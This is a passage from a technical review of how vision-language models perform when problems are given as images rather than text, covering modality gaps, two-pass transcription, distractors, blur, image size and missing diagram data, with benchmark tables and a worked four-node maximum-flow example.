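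Some studies find clearer benefits. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, GraphTMI, in which adding images consistently improved results over text alone. In *Graph-to-Vision* (2025), adding images to structured text raised the average grade from 3.72 to 4.07, while a model given no graph got 1.51. But the text left out some of the information in the images, so the images weren't fully redundant.

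Adding a diagram can also lower accuracy. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of a set of spatial puzzles from text alone but only 2.8% when it also received pictures of them. It had particular trouble matching positions in the picture to the grid coordinates in the text.

### Deciding whether to include the diagram

None of these tests directly measures whether a redundant diagram makes extracted data more accurate, so the advice in this section is inference.

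If the text contains every number and relation, and a solver will compute the answer, the diagram should probably be left out of the first extraction. The model then mostly has to copy the details and formulate the problem, while the evidence that diagrams help comes mainly from reasoning tasks. Adding a diagram may also leave little room for improvement over the text alone. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 98% on graph problems by writing programs from an exact list of edges, compared with 91% from an image.

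As with exported tables, the image is worth including when the text might be incomplete. An email could list the capacity of every pipe but omit the direction of flow, which only the diagram's arrowheads show. Someone has to check the text for such gaps before treating the diagram as redundant.

When a model has to answer without a solver, a small, uncluttered diagram is worth trying. For a large network, several pictures of its parts may work better than one crowded one, though the evidence comes from factual questions, not flow problems.

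Asking the model whether it needs the diagram is unlikely to help. On the maximum-flow problems, Javadov and colleagues gave models either the matrix or the drawing and asked what they would answer if they had both. In the median case, the models predicted no changes, but adding the missing input changed 34.4% of their answers.

A safer approach is to run the intended model on the same sample of problems with and without the diagram, allowing enough tokens for it to finish. The comparison should score the extracted data against the true data and count how many problems improve and how many get worse. If nine improve and one gets worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If seven improve and three get worse, the figure is 34%, and the sample is too small to justify the cost of adding the diagram.

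## The same problem as text and as an image

A redundant diagram adds to what a model receives, so it can't show what the model loses when an image replaces text. To measure that loss, researchers give a model the same problem in both forms and compare the scores:

$$\text{modality gap} = \text{accuracy on the text} - \text{accuracy on the image}.$$

Published gaps between performance on text and on images range from below zero to more than 60 percentage points, and researchers disagree about the cause. Sharper images should help if models misread them, but if models read correctly and then reason badly, it may work better to have them transcribe the image and solve the problem from the transcript.

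### Keeping the content the same

The simplest method is to render the question's text as an image. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,500 questions taken from existing tests of perception, reasoning and knowledge. A thousand of them come with a photograph or diagram, which is included in both versions, so only the question itself changes from text to image.

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces individual words with pictures. In a question about drawing aces from a pack, for example, pictures replace the words "cards" and "aces". The benchmark has 1,516 multiple-choice questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly from the text, failed when the chosen words were deleted, and succeeded again when captions replaced the pictures. The pictures therefore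 carry information that matters, which makes the gap larger than it would be with decorative pictures.

Replacing words with pictures preserves the content less exactly than printing the words does, because a picture shows only one example of the general idea a word names. Two people picking the intended concept from four options were right for 92% and 89% of 213 pictures. If their mistakes were spread evenly, more than a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person might misidentify. But Claude Opus 4.6 answered 92.6% of the questions correctly with the pictures, so unclear pictures can't explain most of the larger gaps.

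### The size of the gap

On VISTA-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 81.9% when questions were given as text and 80.3% when the same questions were printed in images, while GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. Among open models, size is a poor predictor of the drop. InternVL3.5-241B lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with about one-thirtieth as many parameters, lost only 0.3.

Part of this gap comes from poor legibility. Liu and colleagues varied the lettering, setting 562 questions in 9-point type and 479 in a brush-style script. Some images have both, and 57% have at least one. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 7.7 points on the small type and 9.2 on the brush script, but almost nothing on larger or plainer lettering.

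Multiple-choice questions may also hide some misreadings, since the options help a model guess a blurred word. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost less than a percentage point on the multiple-choice questions but fell from 73.7% to 50.0% on the 38 open ones. The drop on the open questions amounts to only nine answers, but writing out instance data is like answering an open question, because the model has no options to choose from.

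Hua and colleagues tested 42 models, and all of them did worse with images than with text. The gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models built for reasoning lost 10.1 points on average and the others 25.5. When they rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filter, nine models kept the same ranking, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose to 7.7. The size of a gap therefore seems to depend partly on which model helped choose the questions.

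Pictures take up many more tokens than the words they replace, so the longer input might itself lower a model's accuracy. To check, Hua and colleagues restored all the words and added the same number of plain white images, at the same size. All nine models tested scored within one point of their text-only accuracy, which rules out input length as the main cause.

They also replaced each word with a picture of the printed word. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with text, 97.6% with printed words and 90.3% with natural pictures. In seven of the nine models, natural pictures caused 72% to 95% of the total loss. The other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, lost nearly as much from printed words as from natural pictures. Stronger models therefore have little trouble reading a few words through the vision encoder, but more trouble recognising what a picture stands for.

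The results for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, show how much the gap depends on the test. The table includes figures from Liu and colleagues and from Hua and colleagues. All the other rows come from tests reported in *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Content | Text (%) | Image (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 95.8 | 96.5 | −0.7 |
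| ARC | School science questions | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 81.3 | 80.1 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 92.3 | 90.9 | 1.4 |
| TokenSwap | MMLU questions with words replaced by pictures | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
| VISTA-Bench | Mixed questions in varied lettering | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| QASPER | Questions about scientific papers | 51.9 | 77.3 | −25.3 |

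The three groups may have run GPT-5.2 with different settings, but their results vary too much to treat any single number as its modality gap.

### Answers without the working

Sun and colleagues found the largest gap in Qwen3-VL-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images of the same problems. Its answers averaged 617 characters for the text versions and 32 for the images.

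In one problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the next, and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. Given the problem as text, the model worked out that the trail should take 3 hours, leaving 1 hour for the last 6 miles, and correctly answered 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it wrote only an answer, 12.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models tend to reason less when given an image, and that this causes most of the modality gap. They tested the idea by adding the sentence "Please think step-by-step" to the image. They also had models transcribe the problem and solve it, either within a single query or by two-pass reading, in which the model solves the problem from its own transcript in a separate query. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. GPT-5.2 was not part of the step-by-step test.

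| Model | Text | Image | Image with "think step-by-step" | Transcribe and solve in one query | Two-pass reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | – | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 87.0 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
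| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 73.2 | 75.9 | 55.1 |

The explanation fits the results for Qwen3-VL-8B well. Adding one sentence recovered 56 of the 63 lost points, which would be impossible if the model couldn't read the problems. Two-pass reading recovered all 63.

The other models' results support the theory less. Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B have a large gap between text and image in this table, and InternVL3-8B wrote slightly longer answers from images (an average of 142 words, against 131 from text), yet scored 35 points lower. On MMLU, it wrote far more from images (122 words against 5), often because it transcribed the question first, and still scored 26 points lower. Pixtral-12B wrote shorter answers from images but scored slightly higher than from text. It rarely solved the problems in either form until it was told to reason.

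Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and human reviewers classify 5,245 errors. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text, as expected if models were skipping their working. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared errors within the same model and benchmark.

The wording and placement of the instructions may matter as much as the image. Sun and colleagues' standard prompt asks the model to enclose "only the final answer" in a pair of tags, which a model could interpret as a request to leave out the working. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the problems when both the problem and this instruction were in the image, but only 4.5% when the problem stayed in the image and the instruction was given as text. The problem was in the image both times, so the difficulty of reading it there can't explain the 90-point drop.

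### Lettering and page layout

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how the problem is printed. Sun and colleagues compared a standard font with a typewriter-style font, a handwriting font and white letters on black. The choice changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and 38 of the 60 comparisons with the standard font were statistically significant. Only the handwriting font lowered accuracy on average.

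Illegible handwriting doesn't seem to be the whole reason. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B got only 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong when transcribing samples of the handwriting, and their transcription errors on a problem didn't predict whether they answered it correctly. But each sample had only 50 problems, so this check could miss the effect of a single misread number, which can be enough to make an answer wrong.

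Resolution matters mainly below a threshold. On ARC, most models kept their accuracy when Sun and colleagues halved the image's width and height, but got sharply worse as it shrank further. InternVL3.5-8B, which adjusts how it compresses an image, stayed accurate at every size. A compact image in 10-point type scored higher than larger ones.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, fonts of 32 to 48 points generally worked best. Larger fonts made lines wrap more often and didn't improve results further. Page width and margins mattered less. As they varied, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on VISTA-Bench ranged from 50.1% to 52.6%, well below its 59.1% on text.

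Results on QASPER, a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, seem to show that models can do better with images of real pages than with text. Sun and colleagues gave models either QASPER's own text of a paper or images of the original PDF pages, leaving out reference lists and questions that depended on tables or figures. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with the page images. Sun and colleagues suggest that models benefit from having seen many such documents in training.

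Their own control makes this explanation doubtful. When they printed the text on images without the original page layout, GPT-5.2 still scored 70.9%. Familiar layout could therefore account for about 6 of the 25 points, and the other 19 appeared when the text was shown as an image. It is hard to see why a picture of a text would be so much easier to understand than the text itself. A fault in the text condition, such as a badly arranged prompt or damaged text, seems at least as likely. The size of the advantage also depends on the scoring method. GPT-5 judged these answers, while a measure based on shared words rose only from 25.6 to 29.6 when page images replaced text.

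SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia articles, has a different weakness: the text is the passage from the original dataset, but the images are later screenshots of the same articles, whose wording has sometimes changed. When the images showed the original passage and the instructions were given as text, models scored an average of 5.1 points higher than from text alone on a sample of 100 questions.

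The problem in both cases can also affect comparisons between an exported spreadsheet and a screenshot of a dashboard. If the two versions contain different information, the difference in scores reflects both format and content.

### Correct transcripts and wrong answers

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, used two-pass reading to divide the modality gap into two parts. Let $\text{acc}^t$ be accuracy on the original text, $\text{acc}^v$ accuracy on the image, and $\text{acc}^{ext}$ accuracy on the text that the model extracted from the image. Then

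$$\text{acc}^t - \text{acc}^v = (\text{acc}^t - \text{acc}^{ext}) + (\text{acc}^{ext} - \text{acc}^v).$$

The left bracket is the drop in performance when the model's transcript replaces the original text, which should be large if the model misreads the image. The right bracket is the further drop when the model answers directly from the image. Lau and colleagues call this second drop a failure of "reasoning access", meaning the model has read the problem but doesn't apply the reasoning it would use on text.

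They tested four open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, printed in black on white.

| Model | Text (%) | Own transcript (%) | Image (%) | Cost of transcript (points) | Cost of answering from the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
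| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

Performance barely dropped when the transcripts replaced the original text, and three models did slightly better with the transcripts. Almost all of the gap is therefore in the last column.

An unusual layout widens that gap, even when the model still transcribes the problems well. When Lau and colleagues printed the problems in white on black and forced the image into a square, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.4% working from the image and 74.0% working from its own transcript.

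They also stress that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers came on problems it had transcribed correctly, but the full counts show that this is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 351 | 133 | 27% |
| Faulty transcript | 5 | 11 | 69% |
| All problems | 356 | 144 | 29% |

The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, or 97%. If misreading had no effect on its answers, about 97% of its wrong answers would be on problems it had transcribed correctly. The actual share is a little lower, because the model was wrong far more often on problems it had transcribed incorrectly. The other three models show the same pattern.

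The 92% also includes problems that Qwen3-VL-8B can't solve in any form. It gets about 122 of the 500 wrong when they are given as text, so the image adds only about 22 errors. If the 16 badly transcribed problems had the same error rate as the rest, the model would have missed four or five of them instead of 11. Misreading could therefore explain six or seven of the 22 extra errors, a much larger share than 8%. However, some of those 16 problems may be harder, and the good results from transcripts suggest that misreading causes fewer errors than this estimate implies. The most informative count would cover problems that the model solved from text and transcribed correctly but missed from the image.

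### Two results for one model

Lau and colleagues say that answer length doesn't explain the gap they found. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 949 tokens from text and 985 from images. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who saw the same model's answers shrink to a few words.

The prompts probably account for most of the difference. Lau and colleagues told the models to solve every problem "through step-by-step reasoning", while Sun and colleagues' standard prompt didn't. When Sun and colleagues added such an instruction to the image, the model's gap fell from 63 points to 7, close to the 5-point gap that Lau and colleagues found on MATH-500. Image input apparently makes this model less likely to reason unless told to, and a smaller gap remains even when it does reason. The comparison isn't exact, because Sun and colleagues added the instruction only to the images and the two groups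 used different problems.

The smaller gap is more relevant to recovering a specification, because anyone can ask a model to work step by step, and a model in reasoning mode should do so anyway.

Lau and colleagues also tested three models from 2026.

| Model | MATH-500, text (%) | MATH-500, image (%) | GPQA Diamond, text (%) | GPQA Diamond, image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
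| Qwen3.6 27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

The gap averages 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models solve nearly all of MATH-500 in both forms, which leaves little room for a gap. The gap persists on the harder GPQA Diamond questions, but this comparison includes only text and image, so it doesn't separate misreading from poor reasoning. Lau and colleagues describe the same 2,048-token output limit for all models, which is tight for such questions, so unfinished answers may have contributed to the gap. None of the four studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5.

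### When two-pass reading helps

Two-pass reading helped most when a model had a large gap between its text and image scores and could transcribe well. It raised InternVL3-8B's score on GSM8K from 42.5% to 87.9%, above its score on the original text. It made little difference to InternVL3.5-8B, which had no gap.

Transcribing the image first lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same problems from 96.5% to 68.2%. Lau and colleagues' formula would attribute a loss of nearly 28 points to GPT-5.2's transcripts, yet the model can evidently read the problems, since it answers almost perfectly when given the image directly. Something must have gone wrong during transcription. A model may, for example, follow the instructions printed in the image instead of copying them, as Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B did in 15 of 300 outputs in the handwriting check. The formula is informative only if someone also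 inspects the transcripts.

Splitting transcription and solving into two queries can matter more than asking for a transcript. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K when it transcribed and solved each problem in one query, and 94.8% when it used two. On MATH-500, Lau and colleagues asked models to describe the image and then solve the problem in a single query, which erased the gap between text and image inputs for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but did almost nothing for Qwen3-VL-8B. The model may keep working from the image while it is still in the input, even though the transcript is there too.

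A different program can also write the transcript. On VISTA-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% from the original text, 52.3% from images, and 56.0% from transcripts by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a specialised document reader. It scored only 33.2% from transcripts by Tesseract, an older text-recognition program. A poor transcript is worse than the image because the model can no longer look at the image to correct errors.

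### Training the gap away

Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve about 7,000 GSM8K training problems given as text, kept the correct solutions, and trained the same model to write those solutions when given the problems as images. They kept the vision encoder fixed, and training took about two hours on one GPU. The model's score on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, and its answers returned to nearly their normal length.

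In one variation on this experiment, keeping the incorrect solutions in the training data still gave 91.3%, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its working. In another, training only the vision encoder gave 85.3%. Since changing either part restores most of the reasoning, the fault seems to lie in how the vision encoder and language model work together, rather than in the language model alone.

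The gap between a model's text and image scores can shrink with little improvement on images. After training on MMLU questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on that benchmark fell from 7.4 points to 0.5, almost entirely because its text score dropped from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its image score rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%.

TIGER, a method from Lau and colleagues, trains a model on problems that it solves from text but misses from an image. Qwen3-VL-8B had about 3,400 such problems. The model attempts each one several times from the image, and training reinforces the better answers. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's image score on MATH-500 from 70.9% to 82.4%, above its original text score.

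Much of that gain comes from general practice at mathematics. When Lau and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems as text, its image score rose to 79.3%, so images accounted for about 3 of the 11.5 points. Images made a much larger difference for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose score rose from 39.9% to 45.9% when trained on text, but to 58.8% when trained on images.

An experiment by Lau and colleagues offers some evidence about how the training works. They took the internal representation of each image from the trained Qwen3-VL-8B and inserted it into the untrained model, whose score rose from 70.9% to 75.2%. The untrained model was therefore already able to solve these extra problems when given a different internal representation of the image. The experiment doesn't show whether the new representation makes the characters clearer or just more similar to text.

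Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on ordinary requests in which pictures replaced some of the words. This reduced its gap on their benchmark from 23.2 points to 16.7, while training on the same requests as plain text increased it to 26.8.

### Printed text and real diagrams

Other evidence suggests that perception matters more than these studies might imply. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attribute 73% of models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped far less with visual questions than with text.

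The two findings are compatible because the tests are hard in different ways. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people find easy, and built them from ones that some model had already got wrong. These questions need little reasoning, so perception errors are bound to make up a large share of the mistakes. MATH-500 presents difficult mathematics in clear print, so most errors on it will involve reasoning. The share of errors due to perception therefore depends at least as much on the mix of questions as on the model.

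Perception matters more for network diagrams and charts than for printed text, which has a fixed reading order. To transcribe a node-link diagram, a model must first trace the lines and match the labels.

The evidence from earlier sections fits this. GPT-5.4 gained 21 points on MM-OptBench when given correct data, and GPT-5-Mini lost 41 points on IntentOpt when given diagrams. Both differences are far larger than the 2 or 3 points that current-generation models lose on printed MATH-500 problems. Poor reasoning from the image may also contribute to them, but neither benchmark reports a two-pass score that would show how much.

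TIGER's results on real images also suggest that models don't learn to read graphics by practising on printed text. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 11.3 points on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, but by only 0.9 on ChartQAPro, a test of chart reading. The remedies for skipped reasoning are therefore worth trying on planning problems, but they are unlikely to fix a misread arrow or a value taken from the wrong axis.

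### Separating reading from reasoning

A score on image problems depends on whether the model read the image correctly, whether it used its full reasoning ability, whether that ability was sufficient, and whether it finished its answer in the required format. Even when a solver does the calculation, the model could leave out constraints if it tends to answer briefly.

Giving a model the same problems in several forms would separate these causes. For the four-node network, the forms could be:

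| Input | Main effect that a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The list "A→B=5, A→C=4, B→D=3, C→D=6" as text | Formulation and reasoning with the correct data |
| A picture of that printed list | Compared with the text list, the cost of using an image at all |
| The node-link diagram | Compared with the printed list, the cost of following lines and matching labels |
| The model's own edge list from the diagram, in a new query | Compared with the text list, the cost of its reading errors |

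Comparing the last two rows would show whether the model does better with its own transcript than with the diagram. If it does, the simplest remedy is to extract the data in one query and write the formulation in another. If both scores are equally low and the model does well with the printed list, it needs to read diagrams better, and a second query won't help.

The comparison is only fair if every version puts the same instruction to reason in the same place and allows enough tokens for the model to finish. Recording the length of each answer would reveal whether the model skipped written reasoning. Using more than one font and layout would show whether the result depends on a particular visual style.

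The edge lists also need checking against the true network for every problem, not only for the failures as in MM-OptBench.

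## Clutter, image size and missing data

Most figures in the tests described so far contain everything the problem needs, in legible print, and little else. Images used in practice are often messier. A figure called cluttered or unclear may have any of four conditions, which change the recovered problem in different ways. The table applies each condition to the four-node network, whose maximum flow is 7.

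| Condition | Example | Correct specification | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many relevant marks | Sixteen more nodes, with their arrows and capacities | Much larger, with every mark included | An arrow goes missing |
| Irrelevant marks | Last year's capacity, 8, in grey beside the 3 on B→D | Unchanged | The model uses the 8, and the maximum flow becomes 9 |
| Poor legibility | A blurred 3 on B→D that could be an 8 | Unchanged | The model reads 8, and the maximum flow becomes 9 |
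| Absent data | No number on B→D | Incomplete | The model makes up a number |

The grey 8 and the blurred 3 can lead to the same wrong answer but need different remedies. Telling the model which year to use should deal with the grey 8, while a sharper scan may make the 3 legible. Neither remedy helps with the blank label, because the number isn't in the image. When a figure has many relevant marks, simplifying it would delete data. Reading it in parts can help, although results for dense charts and network diagrams were mixed.

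### Irrelevant marks

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues took charts, tables, mathematical diagrams and other images from three existing benchmarks. They gave each image an extra detail that was true but did not affect the answer to the question. An image generator made most of the edits, guided by 100 examples from human experts. Reviewers checked every image and kept 506. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

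| Model | Original image | With distractor | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4 | 61.3–75.3 | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

GPT-5's drop amounts to 18 images, while Qwen3-VL-8B's is only six, which could be chance. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models in the table.

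Irrelevant marks may do more harm when a model extracts a whole problem than when it answers a question about a chart. A question usually needs only a few values, and its wording helps the model find them. A request for all the instance data can lead the model to copy every number in the figure, including last year's capacities and the output of a plant that has closed. The request therefore has to state which period, products or sites the problem covers.

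Extra panels can also lower accuracy. *Back to the Question* (November 2026) added unrelated images to questions about a single image and found that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters became less accurate, even when they correctly identified the relevant image. Asking a model which panel it used therefore doesn't rule out interference from the others. Training Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without the extra images raised its accuracy on questions with five extra images by an average of 16 points. For a model without this training, cropping the dashboard to one panel is simpler, as long as the crop keeps the legend and any filters.

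According to *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025), adding redundant visual elements to charts often made models less accurate, even though those elements repeated correct information.

### Longer reasoning

Sun and colleagues compared reasoning models with their base models and found that distractors reduced the accuracy of each reasoning model more than that of its base model. They report that the reasoning and base models held up about equally well on blurred and noisy images. This difference between distractors and image damage is fairly clear for the Qwen2.5-VL models but weak for Qwen3-VL-8B. On damaged images from general benchmarks, its Thinking version kept 83.4% of its original accuracy and the base version kept 86.3%. With distractors, they kept 95.3% and 98.6%, a gap of almost the same size. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, lost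 about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*. They left mathematical diagrams unchanged and placed one to four irrelevant figures or tables in a blank area beside them. They also added objects to photographs in which the model had to name the main object. They had four open reasoning models answer each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

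Adding distractors to the image lowered accuracy at every answer length but barely changed how much the models wrote. On the mathematical diagrams, most of the drop in accuracy came with the first distractor. Part of that drop may be due to the canvas, which was widened when the first distractor was added and then stayed the same size.

Longer answers also tended to be less accurate, but length may not cause the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test. When Bae and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Flash, it did worse with a high thinking budget than with a low one. Setting a token limit in the prompt made open models write much more but barely changed their accuracy. These results suggest that extra reasoning does little to help models handle irrelevant marks.

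By contrast, irrelevant sentences in the question lengthened Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's reasoning, from an average of 2,558 words with one such sentence to 3,181 with four. Nearly all of the model's reasoning traces mentioned the irrelevant sentences, but only about a quarter mentioned irrelevant figures. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore often find no sign that an irrelevant figure had affected the answer.

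Telling the models to identify the main object and use only its features raised accuracy on the photographs by just 0.5 to 1.2 points.

### Blur, noise and image size

Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, damaged 100 charts in ten ways and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the false statement about each one. On the clean charts, the models got 70, 76 and 88 right. Heavy motion blur reduced these scores to 49, 45 and 77, while heavy JPEG compression reduced them less, to 61, 75 and 85.

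When images were blurred, the models sometimes commented on the image quality or asked for clarification. Claude did so 25 times under heavy motion blur, so part of its lower score may reflect sensible caution. The models hardly ever did this with visual noise or compression. Some of the published numbers need checking, because Claude and Gemini have identical scores and counts of such responses for three of the ten kinds of heavy damage.

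The effect of image damage also depends on the question. In *CHAOS* (2025), another test of damaged charts, speckle noise generally did the most harm and fading the least. But only 2% of the questions needed accurate colour, so fading could do more harm in figures that mark constraints by shading. Performance fell less on questions that mostly asked for a printed value than on ones that needed arithmetic, which is mildly encouraging for data extraction.

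Li and colleagues measured how image size affects models' performance on complete optimisation problems. They shrank every figure in MM-OptBench without changing its proportions, and ran three of the weaker models on all 780 problems at five sizes. The scores are the percentage of problems solved.

| Scale | Share of pixels left | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Qwen-VL-Max | GLM-4.5V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
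| 1.0 | 100% | 21.0 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 20.8 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 19.4 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 13.3 | 11.9 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The differences between the top three rows are too small to interpret. In a separate experiment at full size, also with the sampling temperature at zero, Qwen3-VL-Plus solved 18.1% of the problems, compared with 21.0% in the table. That gap is larger than any change in the table between full size and 0.6. The drop at 0.4 is harder to attribute to chance, because all three models lost accuracy and the average fell by about a third. At 0.2, where a digit 20 pixels tall shrinks to 4, the models solved almost nothing.

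These results may not apply to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which weren't tested, or to their successors. The three weaker models mostly solve easy problems, whose figures tend to have fewer marks. A stronger model also solves many hard problems, and shrinking their denser figures could hurt its performance more, but it may also be better at reading small print.

The scale factor is also a poor guide for other images, because their text may be larger or smaller than MM-OptBench's. It is more useful to check the height of the smallest digit after scaling.

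Enlarging an image doesn't restore lost detail. Bae and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the same photographs at widths from 128 to 2,048 pixels. Its accuracy was highest at about 512 to 1,024 pixels and slightly lower at 2,048, twice the original width.

### A blank capacity label

Suppose the four-node diagram is perfectly sharp but has no number on B→D. Call the missing capacity $c$. The route through B can carry at most 5 units because of A→B, and at most $c$ because of B→D. The route through C still carries 4. The maximum flow is therefore

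$$F(c) = 4 + \min(5, c), \qquad c \ge 0,$$

which lies between 4, when B→D can carry nothing, and 9, when it can carry 5 or more. A sound reply gives this range and names the missing label, or asks for the number.

The formula also shows that sending 4 units through C is optimal whatever $c$ is, so that part of the plan can go ahead. The planner may not need the exact capacity of B→D. If someone can confirm that it is at least 5 units, the answer is 9.

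A model that fills in the missing capacity without flagging it hides all of this, because the solver still reports its result as an optimum. If the model copies the 5 from A→B, the solver returns 9 and sends 5 units along B→D, which is two more than the edge can carry if its true capacity is 3. Omissions can also act as less obvious guesses. Leaving B→D out of the edge list is equivalent to assuming a capacity of 0 and gives 4, while keeping the edge but omitting its limit is equivalent to assuming unlimited capacity and gives 9.

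Some blanks have a meaning. An empty cell in the adjacency matrix meant there was no arrow, and some diagrams label only the links that have a limit. If a legend or the text states such a rule, the model should apply it instead of asking. A blank label at least leaves a visible gap, unlike the minimum output in the power example, which appeared only when someone pointed at the chart.

### Missing figures

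Models can be very good at noticing that a whole figure is missing. In *Seeing Is Solving* (*Journal of Educational Data Mining*), Croteau and Heffernan tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 376 middle-school mathematics problems that can't be solved without their figure. Each model tried every problem three times with the figure and three times without it. The table counts a problem as solved if at least two of the three attempts were right. The third column of numbers, calculated from the published counts, leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

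| Model | Solved with figure (%) | Refused with figure (%) | Right when it answered, with figure (%) | Refused without figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.7 | 10.7 | 65 | 96.1 |
| o3 | 52.4 | 19.1 | 66 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6 | 15.6 | 51 | 97.7 |
| Grok 4 | 40.2 | 31.7 | 59 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 13.3 | 43 | 96.8 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 34.0 | 6.7 | 37 | 95.4 |

Without the figure, the models answered at most 4.6% of the time, and some of those answers were right by luck. This low rate is probably due in part to the response format, which required the model to state whether the problem was solvable and so made refusing as easy as answering. Requests for solver code usually have no such field.

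### Missing parts

Models are much less likely to point out missing information when only part of it is gone. Shin and colleagues covered about 7% of each chart, choosing areas with important details such as axis labels and legends. Correct answers fell from 70 to 60 for GPT-4o, from 76 to 65 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 88 to 76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often answered from what remained without mentioning the covered area. Some questions were evidently still answerable, so not all of these answers were guesses.

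Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared several ways of making a question unanswerable. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning and a strong instruction to decline when unsure. On science and engineering questions, the model declined 78.5% of the time when they rewrote the question to ask for something unavailable, but only 26.2% of the time when they masked or cropped the image. On questions about long documents, it declined 86.4% of the time when they removed the evidence and 37.6% when they introduced a contradiction, such as a false caption or a changed unit.

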